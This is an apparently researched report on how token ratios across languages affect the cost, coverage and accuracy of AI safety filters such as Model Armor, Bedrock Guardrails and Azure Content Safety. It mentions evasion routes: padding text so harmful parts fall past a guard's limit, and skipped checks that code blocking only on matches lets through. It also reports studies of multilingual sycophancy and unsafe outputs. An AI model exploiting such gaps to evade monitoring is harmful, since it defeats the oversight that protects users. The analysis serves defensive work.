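Azure AI Content Safety also charges per block of up to 1,000 characters, which it calls a text record. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* defines a character as a Unicode code point, so an accent or vowel sign with its own code point counts separately. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide from a company that sells Azure cost-management software, lists the price as $0.38 per 1,000 records.

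| Service | Billing unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | token | $0.10 per million, after 2 million free a month |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, content filter | up to 1,000 characters | $0.15 per 1,000 units |
| Azure AI Content Safety | up to 1,000 Unicode code points | $0.38 per 1,000 records |
| OpenAI moderation | none | free, with rate limits |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | none | free |

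Prices have fallen quickly. AWS cut its content-filter price by 80% in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Microsoft charged $0.75 per 1,000 records when it launched its service (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023), about twice the current price. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) cost $0.10 per million tokens, while its successor, *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), is free. The fivefold cut at AWS is larger than the token ratio of most languages, which has a median of around 2.

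The provider of a free service still pays for the computing power it uses. A high token ratio affects the service's customers only through the rate limit.

### The same text in four languages

Billing by the character costs less for languages that express more in each character. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) compares how many bytes the same content takes in 1,155 languages. Burmese takes 5.10 times as many bytes as English, and Georgian takes 4.34 times as many. The paper splits this ratio into two factors, the number of bytes per character and the number of characters the content needs. Billing by the character removes only the first factor.

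Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights illustrates the second factor. It has 170 characters in English, 43 in Chinese, about 189 in Hindi and about 103 in Amharic. In Amharic's Ethiopic script, a consonant and its vowel form one character. Hindi's Devanagari script usually adds the vowel as a separate sign, which Unicode counts as another character.

One short article of the Declaration gives only rough ratios. Arnett and colleagues found that byte ratios from the whole Declaration, about twenty lines of text, had a correlation of 0.74 with those from FLORES-200, compared with 0.94 for ratios from the much longer Bible.

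The table below uses these ratios to estimate the price of checking two texts. One is an exchange from AWS's pricing example, with a 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer. The other is a 6,000-character document. Both lengths are for English, at five characters per token. Prices are for checking 1,000 copies of each text and ignore free allowances.

| Text | Service | English | Chinese | Hindi | Amharic |
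|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Model Armor | $0.034 | $0.037 | $0.046 | $0.06–0.08 |
| Question and answer | Bedrock content filter | $0.45 | $0.30 | $0.45 | $0.30 |
| Question and answer | Azure | $1.14 | $0.76 | $1.14 | $0.76 |
| Document | Model Armor | $0.12 | $0.13 | $0.16 | $0.20–0.30 |
| Document | Bedrock content filter | $0.90 | $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.60 |
| Document | Azure | $2.28 | $0.76 | $2.66 | $1.52 |

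The Model Armor rows are the least certain, because Google does not name the tokenizer on its product page. They use Gemma 3's ratios as estimates for Chinese and Hindi. For Amharic, Somide's figure of 2.47 under Gemma 4 compares tokens per word, so it is probably too high for texts with the same content. Article 1 has 20 words in Amharic and 30 in English, and adjusting for that difference would lower the ratio to about 1.6. If Model Armor's tokenizer split Amharic as GPT-4o's does, the ratio would be between 4.9 and 7.4, and the Amharic document would cost $0.59 to $0.88.

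The billing unit changes which languages cost more to check. Amharic is the most expensive of the four when billed by the token, but cheaper than English when billed by the character. For the document, Chinese costs slightly more than English by the token and a third as much by the character. Hindi costs more than English under both units. Prices remain unequal under character billing, which agrees with the finding by Petrov and colleagues, cited by Serval, that per-character pricing does not remove the disparity.

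Rounding up hides these differences in short messages. A 300-character English message would be roughly 76 characters in Chinese, 334 in Hindi and 182 in Amharic, so AWS and Microsoft would charge one unit for each. Near the boundary between units, rounding exaggerates the difference. A 950-character English message fits in one unit, but its Hindi translation would be about 1,056 characters and cost twice as much to check.

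The price depends more on the service than on the language. The English document costs 7.5 times as much to check with Bedrock as with Model Armor, and 19 times as much with Azure. The services detect different things, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value.

A low price is useful only if the filter works in the language being checked. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Hindi and Chinese for the content filter but not Amharic, and warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." The table's Amharic prices for Bedrock are therefore only what the billing rule would produce. Amharic is listed for the forbidden-topics filter. Odia, which has one of the highest token ratios in India, is listed for neither filter.

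Checking Hindi or Chinese text also requires the service's Standard tier. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier supports many more languages. Both tiers cost the same in AWS's main price list, but the Standard tier may send text to data centres in another region for processing, which could rule it out for an operator that must keep its data in one place. The *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page lists only the Classic tier for AWS's separate European cloud, where the content filter costs about €0.26 per 1,000 text units.

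### Computing time and delay

An operator that runs its own guard pays for hardware, and the token ratio determines how many messages that hardware can handle. Lenin and colleagues measured HaloGuard 2.0, which scores every token of a reply, at 2,705 tokens per second on one H100 chip while it checked 64 replies at once. At that speed, one chip can check about 6.8 400-token English replies per second, or about 2.3 equivalent replies per second in a language with *r* = 3.

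At an assumed chip rental price of $3 an hour, the guard costs about $0.31 per million tokens, three times as much as Model Armor. A busy operator could probably lower this cost. Going from one reply to 64 lengthened each step by only 6.7%, so the chip may have room for more replies.

Computation usually grows in proportion to *r*, but it can grow faster in long texts. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so part of the work grows with the square of the length. At *r* = 3, that part becomes nine times as large. This matters little for a short message, where most of the work is a fixed amount per token. HaloGuard avoids much of the growth because 18 of its 24 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of going back over the earlier tokens. Each step took 22.2 to 22.8 milliseconds at reply lengths of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

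The user waits longer only if the guard is slower than the main model. Suppose the main model takes 10 milliseconds per token and the guard takes 23.7, HaloGuard's time with 64 replies. If both use the same tokenizer and the user sees only text that the guard has scored, the delays are:

| | English, 400 tokens | *r* = 3, 1,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 4.0 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
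| With the guard | 9.5 seconds | 28.4 seconds |
| Added delay | 5.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Increase | 137% | 137% |

The percentage is the same in both languages, but a user of the second language waits an extra 16.4 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for a user of the first. Checking a user's message normally takes less time than checking a reply of the same length, because the guard can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

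### Percentages and absolute costs

Companies often report the cost of monitoring as a percentage of the cost of running the main model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers added about 24% to the computation. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that needs about one fortieth as much computation as a classifier that reads every exchange in full.

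Such a percentage can be the same in every language while the absolute cost differs widely. If the monitor and the main model use the same tokenizer, and neither has a long fixed prompt, a higher *r* multiplies both costs equally and the percentage doesn't change. A 24% overhead on a 400-token English reply costs as much as 96 more tokens. In a language with *r* = 5, the same reply has 2,000 tokens and the overhead costs as much as 480 more. A company could truthfully report 24% for both languages while spending five times as much to monitor the second.

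The monitor's percentage overhead varies by language if the monitor and the main model use different tokenizers. The overhead in a given language is the English overhead multiplied by the monitor's token ratio (tokens in that language relative to English) and divided by the main model's. If the monitor used Qwen2.5's tokenizer and the main model used GPT-4o's, an overhead of 24% in English would become 68% in Hindi.

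A long policy prompt pushes the percentage the other way, as a customer support bot shows. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of running one on GPT-4o for 100,000 chats a month, with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens per chat in English. At their exchange rate, the bill was about $600 in English and $3,004 in Odia, where *r* is 5.01. Now add one of two monitors, both with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The first is a simple classifier at $0.10 per million tokens. The second is GPT-4o itself, with a 1,500-token policy prompt and a negligible output, at the $2.50 per million input tokens that the bill implies. Each monitor reads every chat once, without caching:

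| Monthly cost | English | Odia |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | $600 | $3,004 |
| Classifier | $12 (2% of the main model) | $60 (2%) |
| GPT-4o as monitor | $675 (113%) | $1,878 (63%) |

Compared with English, Odia adds about $2,400 to the main model's bill and $48 to the classifier's, so with a cheap classifier most of the extra cost comes from the main model. The GPT-4o monitor costs $1,203 more in Odia, although its overhead looks much lower as a percentage.

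Even a classifier can add a lot to the bill when the main model is cheap. eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.825 per million input tokens and $4.125 per million output tokens outside Google's global region. At those rates, 1,000 copies of AWS's example exchange cost $1.27 in English. Model Armor would add 2.7% to that, Bedrock's content filter 35% and Azure 90%. In Hindi, with *r* = 1.34, Model Armor would still add 2.7%, but Bedrock would add only 26% and Azure 67%, because their charges stay the same while the main model costs more. Google plans to double these Gemini prices on January 1, 2027, which would halve all the percentages without changing what the checks cost.

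Differences in price between models can also exceed the differences between languages. Arimbur and colleagues found that the English version of their support bot cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B. Most providers charge in dollars, which adds a further cost for operators who earn in another currency. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. A check whose dollar price stayed the same therefore became 51% more expensive in naira, whether the text was in English or Yoruba.

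## How much text a safety filter reads before its limit

A monitor's input limit is usually a fixed number of tokens. The effective window expresses how much content fits within it, in English tokens:

effective window = *W* ÷ *r*

Here *W* is the limit and *r* is the token ratio under the monitor's own tokenizer. Roy and colleagues apply this formula to GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window and find that it holds only as much Bengali text as would take 82,000 tokens in English, and as much Yoruba as would take 54,000. Those are still long documents, but guard models have much smaller windows, so the loss can affect an ordinary message. Most guards have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Na's LeanGuard takes only 512, while Google's Model Armor now screens up to 65,536.

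| Limit in tokens | English | *r* = 1.8 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 284 | 102 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 569 | 205 | 114 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,138 | 410 | 228 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 36,409 | 13,107 | 7,282 |

The three ratios are close to those for Marathi with GPT-4o's tokenizer and for Bengali and Santali with Qwen2.5's. At *r* = 9, a guard with a 512-token limit can process about two sentences of news text.

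Suppose a user sends a message of 800 English tokens to a chatbot whose guard has a 1,024-token window. The guard reads all of it. A translation with *r* = 1.8 has 1,440 tokens, so 416 tokens (29%) are past the limit. The message fits only in languages where *r* is at most 1,024 ÷ 800 = 1.28. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, Spanish (1.26) just fits, but French (1.36) does not. Most of the translations that Serval measured would also be too long, whichever of the six tokenizers the guard used.

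If the guard needs a policy prompt of *S* tokens, a window of *W* tokens has room for a message equivalent to (*W* − *S*) ÷ *r* English tokens, where *r* is how many tokens the language uses for each English token. A 300-token prompt in a 1,024-token window leaves room for 724 tokens of English, or the equivalent of about 145 at *r* = 5. A long prompt narrows the relative gap in cost, but English still fits five times as much text in the window.

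A guard can also accept longer texts than its developers trained it on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard for Russian and English that accepts 40,960 tokens, although its developers trained it on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. About 99% of the training texts had 805 tokens or fewer, not counting the policy prompt. The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens in 46 languages, but the translations they added had a median of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553. A long message in Hindi could therefore fit HaloGuard's window and still be longer than any translation in its training data.

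### What happens past the limit

The simplest way to handle a text that is too long is to truncate it, or cut it to length. The guard then labels the remaining part, and nothing in the result shows that some of the text is missing. In the 800-token example, the operator would get the same "safe" label for the French or Marathi message as for the English one.

Which end the software cuts also matters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt starts with the policy and ends with the message to judge. Oblakov and colleagues warn that cutting from the right would remove the message, while cutting from the left would remove the policy. Their code doesn't truncate, and they advise anyone who needs a length cap to shorten the earlier conversation in the middle of the prompt. People can also exploit truncation by padding a message so that the harmful part falls outside what the guard reads.

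A service can instead return an error, so the operator at least knows that the check failed. But the error may be misleading. In April 2024 a developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, that an older version of OpenAI's moderation service rejected a Chinese text of 6,000 characters but accepted its first 5,999. According to the error message, the account had used up its 150,000 tokens a minute, but waiting five minutes didn't help.

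The developer was checking a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Korean made up 0.51% of the collection and 66.44% of the errors, while English made up 54.92% of the collection and 6.85% of the errors. A Korean text was therefore about 1,000 times as likely to cause an error as an English one.

A higher token ratio probably doesn't explain all of this. The service counted 20,493 tokens in the 6,000 characters, or 3.4 per character, but even byte fallback would give only three tokens for a common Chinese character. Another forum member found that the first 6,205 characters of the same text went through, which a simple length limit would not allow. The thread ended without an explanation. The developer worked around the error by splitting a failing text in half, checking both halves and flagging the whole text if either half was unsafe. A collaborator had instead been cutting off the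 last tenth of the text and retrying until the error stopped, which left the end of the text unchecked with no error to show it.

A safety tool may also stop working correctly below its documented limit. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, tested an Azure feature that checks whether an answer agrees with its source material. The feature returned a length error at 7,501 characters, as J C expected from Microsoft's documentation, but it stopped giving correct results at 751 characters without returning an error. This is one user's report about a preview version, but it shows why an operator should test long inputs before relying on a published limit.

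### Model Armor's limit since 2025

Google Cloud has changed both Model Armor's limit and how the service handles longer text. In mid-2025, it listed a limit of 2,000 tokens for the filter that detects prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safety rules), and 10,000 tokens for filters on hate speech and other harmful content. Google Cloud said that past the limit, accuracy would fall "but no error is returned".

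According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, in July 2025 the prompt-injection limit rose to 10,000 tokens and the service began to report when it had skipped detection. In August 2026 the limit for both kinds of filter rose to 65,536 tokens.

| Period | Prompt-injection limit | Content that fits at *r* = 5 | Result for longer text if the filter finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 2,000 | 400 | no error |
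| From July 2025 | 10,000 | 2,000 | "skipped" |
| From August 2026 | 65,536 | 13,107 | "skipped" |

This increase is larger than almost any token ratio. Even at *r* = 14, the current limit covers the equivalent of 4,681 English tokens, more than twice the mid-2025 limit for English text. The inequality between languages is as large as before, but it now affects long documents rather than ordinary messages.

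According to the November 2026 version of Google Cloud's quota page, a filter that detects something returns MATCH_FOUND, even if the text is over the limit. If it detects nothing, it returns NO_MATCH_FOUND for a text within the limit and EXECUTION_SKIPPED for a longer one. An English document of 20,000 tokens could therefore get NO_MATCH_FOUND while its 100,000-token translation (*r* = 5) gets EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

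An operator can't tell from EXECUTION_SKIPPED alone that a text was too long, because Google Cloud's programming reference notes that a server error or a permission problem can produce the same code. The result also includes a message that gives the reason. To find out whether long texts in some languages are going unchecked, an operator would have to log that message and the text's language.

Model Armor has no token limit when an application streams text to it in real time. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* also lists no direct token limit for Google's workplace assistant.

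Other companies have raised their limits too. Tatsumi (2025) announced in *July 16, 2025* that Arthur, which sells AI monitoring software, would raise the limit on a toxicity filter from 1,200 tokens to 8,000. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to change a setting to get the new limit, so those who missed the notice may have kept the old one.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

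Google Cloud gives Model Armor's limit as 65,536 tokens, or approximately 262,144 characters, which is four characters per token. Firebase's *Count tokens for Gemini models*, a guide for app developers, uses the same ratio and says that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The ratio therefore describes English, and in other languages 65,536 tokens and 262,144 characters are different amounts of text.

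It is unclear whether Model Armor enforces the limit of 65,536 tokens or the one of 262,144 characters. Tokens are more likely, because the quota page links to a guide on counting Gemini tokens and the message for an overlong text mentions a "token limit". But the release notes mention a "translation process" for non-English requests, and if Model Armor translates a text into English before counting its tokens, the token ratio would hardly matter. An operator could partly settle this by submitting a harmless Chinese text of 150,000 characters, which is well under the character limit but probably over the token limit. A "skipped" result with the token-limit message would suggest that Model Armor counts the tokens of the original text.

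The filter that looks for sensitive data, such as credit card numbers, has a separate limit of 0.5 MB. Google says this is about 130,000 tokens of English and that the number varies in other languages, whose characters may take more bytes. The table below estimates how much content fits under each kind of limit, measured in English tokens of four characters. It uses the same rough ratios as the price estimates, with character and byte counts from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

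| Language | 65,536 tokens | 262,144 characters | 0.5 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66,000 | 66,000 | 130,000 |
| Chinese | 60,000 | 260,000 | 170,000 |
| Hindi | 49,000 | 59,000 | 44,000 |
| Amharic | 27,000–41,000 | 110,000 | 82,000 |

Chinese gets slightly less room than English under the token limit but four times as much under the character limit. It also gets more room than English under the byte limit, because its texts use few enough characters to offset the three bytes each one takes. Hindi gets only a third as much room as English under the byte limit. Burmese would get about a fifth, since it needs about five times as many bytes as English. A better tokenizer can shrink the disadvantage under a token limit, but the disadvantage under a byte limit comes from the text encoding, so changing the filter's model doesn't affect it.

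The byte limit can also affect the other filters. Since September 2026, operators have been able to give Model Armor exclusion rules, lists of words or patterns that it should not treat as violations. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB of a text. If a filter finds a match in a longer text that the rules don't cover in that first part, the result is EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of a match.

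An English text larger than 0.5 MB is far over the token limit, but a Hindi text of that size may not be. By the ratios above, a Hindi document of 210,000 characters would take up about 560,000 bytes but stay within the main limit, whether Model Armor counts tokens or characters. The filter could read the entire document, find a violation and still report a skipped check.

Microsoft's *Text Operations* limits each Azure AI Content Safety request to 10,000 characters (Unicode code points), and Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?* gives the same limit for another moderation service. By the Article 1 counts, a 10,000-character text holds as much content as an English text of about 9,000 characters if it is in Hindi, 16,500 if it is in Amharic, and 40,000 if it is in Chinese.

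For Hindi, the choice between a character limit and a token limit can matter more than the size of the limit. Azure's 10,000-character limit covers about 2,500 tokens of English, or Hindi text equivalent to 2,250 English tokens. A guard with Qwen3's tokenizer and a 2,048-token window would cover nearly as much English, but its Hindi coverage would be equivalent to only 449 English tokens, a fifth of Azure's.

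Software that connects applications to Azure can get around the limit by splitting the text. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes how LiteLLM, which routes requests between applications and AI services, breaks longer text at word boundaries and submits each piece separately. A splitter that looks for spaces would have trouble with Chinese or Khmer, where a whole paragraph may contain none. If the pieces don't overlap, a sentence that crosses a boundary is split between them.

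### Overlapping windows

A sliding window avoids that problem by making the pieces overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses this method for text of any length. The guard reads the first *w* tokens, moves forward by *s* tokens, reads another *w*, and continues to the end. If it labels any window unsafe, the system flags the whole text. The operator can change *s* without retraining the guard, and the developers suggest setting it to half the window length.

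For a text of *L* tokens that is longer than one window, the number of passes is

passes = 1 + ⌈(*L* − *w*) ÷ *s*⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With *w* = 4,096 and *s* = 2,048, a text of 10,000 tokens takes 1 + ⌈5,904 ÷ 2,048⌉ = 4 passes. At *r* = 5, the same content has 50,000 tokens and takes 1 + ⌈45,904 ÷ 2,048⌉ = 24 passes, six times as many.

The number of passes rises by more than the token ratio, *r*, because the first window covers 4,096 new tokens and each later one covers only 2,048. The difference is largest for a text that just fits one window in English. An English text of 4,096 tokens takes one pass, while its translation takes three at *r* = 1.8 and nine at *r* = 5. For very long texts, the ratio of passes falls back towards *r*. A text of 100,000 English tokens takes 48 passes, and its translation at *r* = 5 takes 244, or 5.1 times as many.

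A longer step makes checking cheaper but reduces the overlap:

| Step | Overlap | English, 10,000 tokens | *r* = 5, 50,000 tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | none | 3 passes | 13 passes | 4.3 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 4 passes | 24 passes | 6.0 |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 7 passes | 46 passes | 6.6 |

A guard that needs a policy prompt would also have to process it in every window, leaving less room for the text.

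Sliding windows cover the whole text in any language, but they give the guard less context in languages that need more tokens. With a 2,048-token overlap, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens always fits within at least one window. At *r* = 5, such a passage holds only as much content as 410 English tokens. Suppose a document describes a chemical and, 1,000 English tokens later, explains what someone plans to do with it. One window will contain both parts in English, but in the translation they are 5,000 tokens apart, so no window can contain both, and each part may look harmless without the other.

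More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm, because a single unsafe label flags the entire text. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts across seven English benchmarks. If every window had that error rate and the errors were independent, the system would wrongly flag 16% of safe texts with 4 windows and 65% of those with 24. The real difference would probably be smaller, since neighbouring windows share half their text and tend to get the same label. Even if the guard were equally accurate on each window in both languages, it could still wrongly flag a larger share of long texts in the language with more tokens.

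The HaloGuard developers intend the method mainly for background checks, because several passes take too long for a filter that must finish before the user gets an answer. Since no window depends on another's result, an operator with spare hardware could run them in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Without parallel processing, a long message that gets an immediate check in English may be checked in another language only after the user has the reply.

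### Conversation history

A conversation can exceed the window even if every message is short. Suppose each exchange has a 100-token question and a 400-token answer in English. A guard with a 2,048-token window can read the last four exchanges in English, but only the last two in a language with *r* = 1.8. At *r* = 5, a single exchange takes 2,500 tokens and no longer fits. A guard with a 65,536-token window can read the last 131 exchanges in English, 72 at *r* = 1.8 and 26 at *r* = 5.

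The meaning of a message often depends on earlier ones. "How much of it would I need?" could be about flour or poison. If the operator drops the oldest messages first, the guard can lose the ones that show which is meant, and it loses them sooner in a language with a high token ratio. The operator could summarize the older messages instead, but *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a summary may leave out details that matter for safety.

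Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no context between them, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, so earlier messages don't count toward its token limit. This treats languages more equally, but only because the filter can't use earlier messages in any of them. An application could include the conversation history in each request, and the token limit would then apply to the whole conversation.

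### Blocking or admitting unchecked text

When a monitor has not read all of a text, the operator has to decide whether to let the text through. Oblakov and colleagues describe the same choice for a guard that is out of service. A "fail-open" system admits everything during the outage, and a "fail-closed" system blocks everything.

If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform for building AI agents skips the check and continues, which can expose unscreened text, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Google's workplace assistant lets the administrator choose what happens in that case, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. LiteLLM's connector to Model Armor blocks documents larger than 4 MB by default, but the operator can change a setting to let them pass unscanned.

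These settings cover outages, errors and oversized files. An application that calls Model Armor directly also needs a rule for text over the token limit, because Model Armor only returns a result and the application must do the blocking. Code that blocks a message only on MATCH_FOUND will let through every text with a skipped check, and its developer may not have considered this case.

The effect on users depends on how long their texts are. Suppose users upload ten harmless documents that would have 2,000, 5,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000, 15,000, 20,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens in English. With a limit of 65,536 tokens in the original language, the number over the limit is:

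| | English | *r* = 1.8 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents over the limit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

An operator who blocks these documents refuses one in ten documents from English speakers and half of the documents from users whose language has *r* = 5, which makes the service less useful in languages with a high token ratio. Admitting them leaves the same shares without a complete check, so monitoring is weaker in those languages.

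Splitting the documents avoids both outcomes but costs more. Even with no overlap between the pieces, the longest document would need at least two requests in English and seven at *r* = 5.

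## Whether more tokens make safety filters less accurate

A filter can misclassify a message even when it processes the whole text. Some researchers think a high token count itself helps cause these errors, because a model may process a word less well when the tokenizer splits it into fragments. If they are right, filtering in languages with high token ratios would be less accurate, as well as cost more and cover less.

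The proposed mechanism starts with how a model represents tokens. The model learns one vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. If *poison* is a single token, its vector can come to represent the word's meaning, because the token appears mainly in texts about poison. A two-letter fragment or a single byte appears in thousands of unrelated words, so its vector carries little meaning. The model has to combine several such vectors to determine what the text is about. If it combines them badly, a filter may miss a threat, and a small guard model has fewer layers in which to combine them.

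Filters may also be less accurate in languages with high token counts because the model was trained on too little text in those languages. A language that is rare in the tokenizer's training text is usually rare in the model's training text too, so it would have both a high token count and poor accuracy even if fragmentation did no harm. A correlation between token counts and errors fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary either fragmentation or the amount of training text while keeping the other fixed.

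### Fertility and general knowledge

The broadest evidence for a link between token counts and accuracy comes from exam questions. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 10 models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages that covers five subjects (elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law). For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line relating a language's fertility (tokens per word) to the model's accuracy in that language.

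All 50 lines sloped downwards, so higher fertility went with lower accuracy. Individually, 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running 50 tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. On the steepest line, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, predicted accuracy is 58% at two tokens per word and 40% at three, compared with 25% for guessing.

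The fifty slopes all have the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because every line uses the same languages. A language with little text online would get a high token count and low scores from most models, which would tilt all the lines the same way. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the effect of fertility from that of training data. Fertility is also higher in languages with long words, such as Zulu, so part of the relationship may be due to word structure.

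Accuracy can change a lot even when text is split into tokens the same way. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its general model V3, so both split text identically. V3 averaged 54.0% across the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%. The gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for V3 and 22.9 for R1. Fragmentation may still have lowered both models' accuracy, but it clearly didn't limit accuracy to V3's level. Guard models may gain less from reasoning, since Na found that it did not improve their accuracy.

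This evidence comes from exams, not safety filters. Answering an economics question requires some knowledge of economics, whereas a filter may only need to detect a request for a weapon. Fragmentation could therefore matter less for filters than for exams, but it could matter more when a filter has to recognise the short, rare words that often mark a threat.

### Fertility and agreement with harmful opinions

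Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, come closer to safety. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The researchers wrote prompts on 33 topics, including tax evasion and drug use, and translated them into 38 languages. For each prompt, they supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model rated as more probable. This table gives the share of cases in which the agreeing reply won:

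| Model | Languages with much training text | Languages with less | Languages almost absent from instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last column covers Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Odia and Assamese. Shah and colleagues call fertility a "core mediator" of the increase, meaning that scarce training text leads to fragmentation, which leads to sycophancy. They did not test this chain. Their regression predicts sycophancy from the amount of training text, the language family and the script, but does not include fertility. They correlated fertility with sycophancy separately for each model. They could have tested mediation by adding fertility to the regression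 and checking whether the effect of training text became smaller.

The regression is hard to interpret. Including script and language family greatly improved its fit, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that language structure matters. But 13 of the 18 scripts are each used by only one language in the study, so a regression with a separate term for each script can match those 13 languages' scores exactly, whatever caused them.

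Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are also exceptions, because their sycophancy doesn't rise with their fertility. Shah and colleagues attribute this to vocabularies designed for Indian languages and treat it as support for their explanation. But if fragmentation caused sycophancy, a better vocabulary would lower both, and the two would still be correlated. The developers also trained these models more on those languages, which could have lowered sycophancy by itself.

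Much of the increase could come from a general failure to understand the language. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and four of the six models are within eight points of 50% in the last column. A failure to understand can't explain every result, because several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on the most dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

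### Refusals by chatbots

In older results, models were safest in English, as they would be if high token counts were the main cause of safety failures, but the results for Hausa fit that explanation less well. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-4 produced harmful content in 1% of cases in English, 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo. All three non-English languages use the Latin alphabet, and Hausa, despite having one of the largest safety gaps, had the lowest tokens-per-word premium of the 20 African languages in Somide's study.

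Newer models have smaller gaps between languages, and not always in the expected direction. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 requests, most of them harmful, to 61 model configurations in ten languages. A configuration is one model with particular settings for how randomly it writes. Each configuration received every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 93–97% of a sample.

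English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Most models appear in four configurations, so these 22 represent only six or seven models. Only about 3% of DeepSeek's responses were unsafe overall, so its ranking of languages may rest on small differences. The difference is large for Grok, with 22.0% of responses unsafe in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

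A second set of requests gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations least safe in English. The group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than in the first set, so which models show the reversal depends partly on the test.

Zhang and colleagues then separated several possible causes with a statistical model that psychologists use to analyse exams. It treats each configuration as a student and each request as a question:

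P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms mean the following:

- θ is how safe the configuration is in English, and δ is how much that changes in another language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.
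- α is how sharply the request separates safe configurations from unsafe ones.

For each request, the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in English had almost no correlation with τ (0.011). So requests that lengthened more in translation did not tend to become unusually hard to handle safely.

This is useful evidence against a token effect on individual requests, but it doesn't show whether languages with high token ratios are harder overall, because that effect would appear in γ or δ and the check covered only τ. The check also used OpenAI's tokenizer for all five model families, although the non-OpenAI families have their own. The estimates of τ don't clearly follow script either. After allowing for γ, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, although both languages use the Latin alphabet. The range was 17–27% in the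 seven other languages, which include Bengali, Thai and Arabic, each with its own script.

Refusals measure filter accuracy only indirectly. Poor comprehension may make a chatbot look safer, because a useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe, but the same problem may cause a filter to let the request through. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for misunderstanding and found that about 4% of its Javanese responses showed it. Excluding these raised the unsafe share only from 15.4% to 16.1%, so misunderstanding does not explain why Grok did worse in English.

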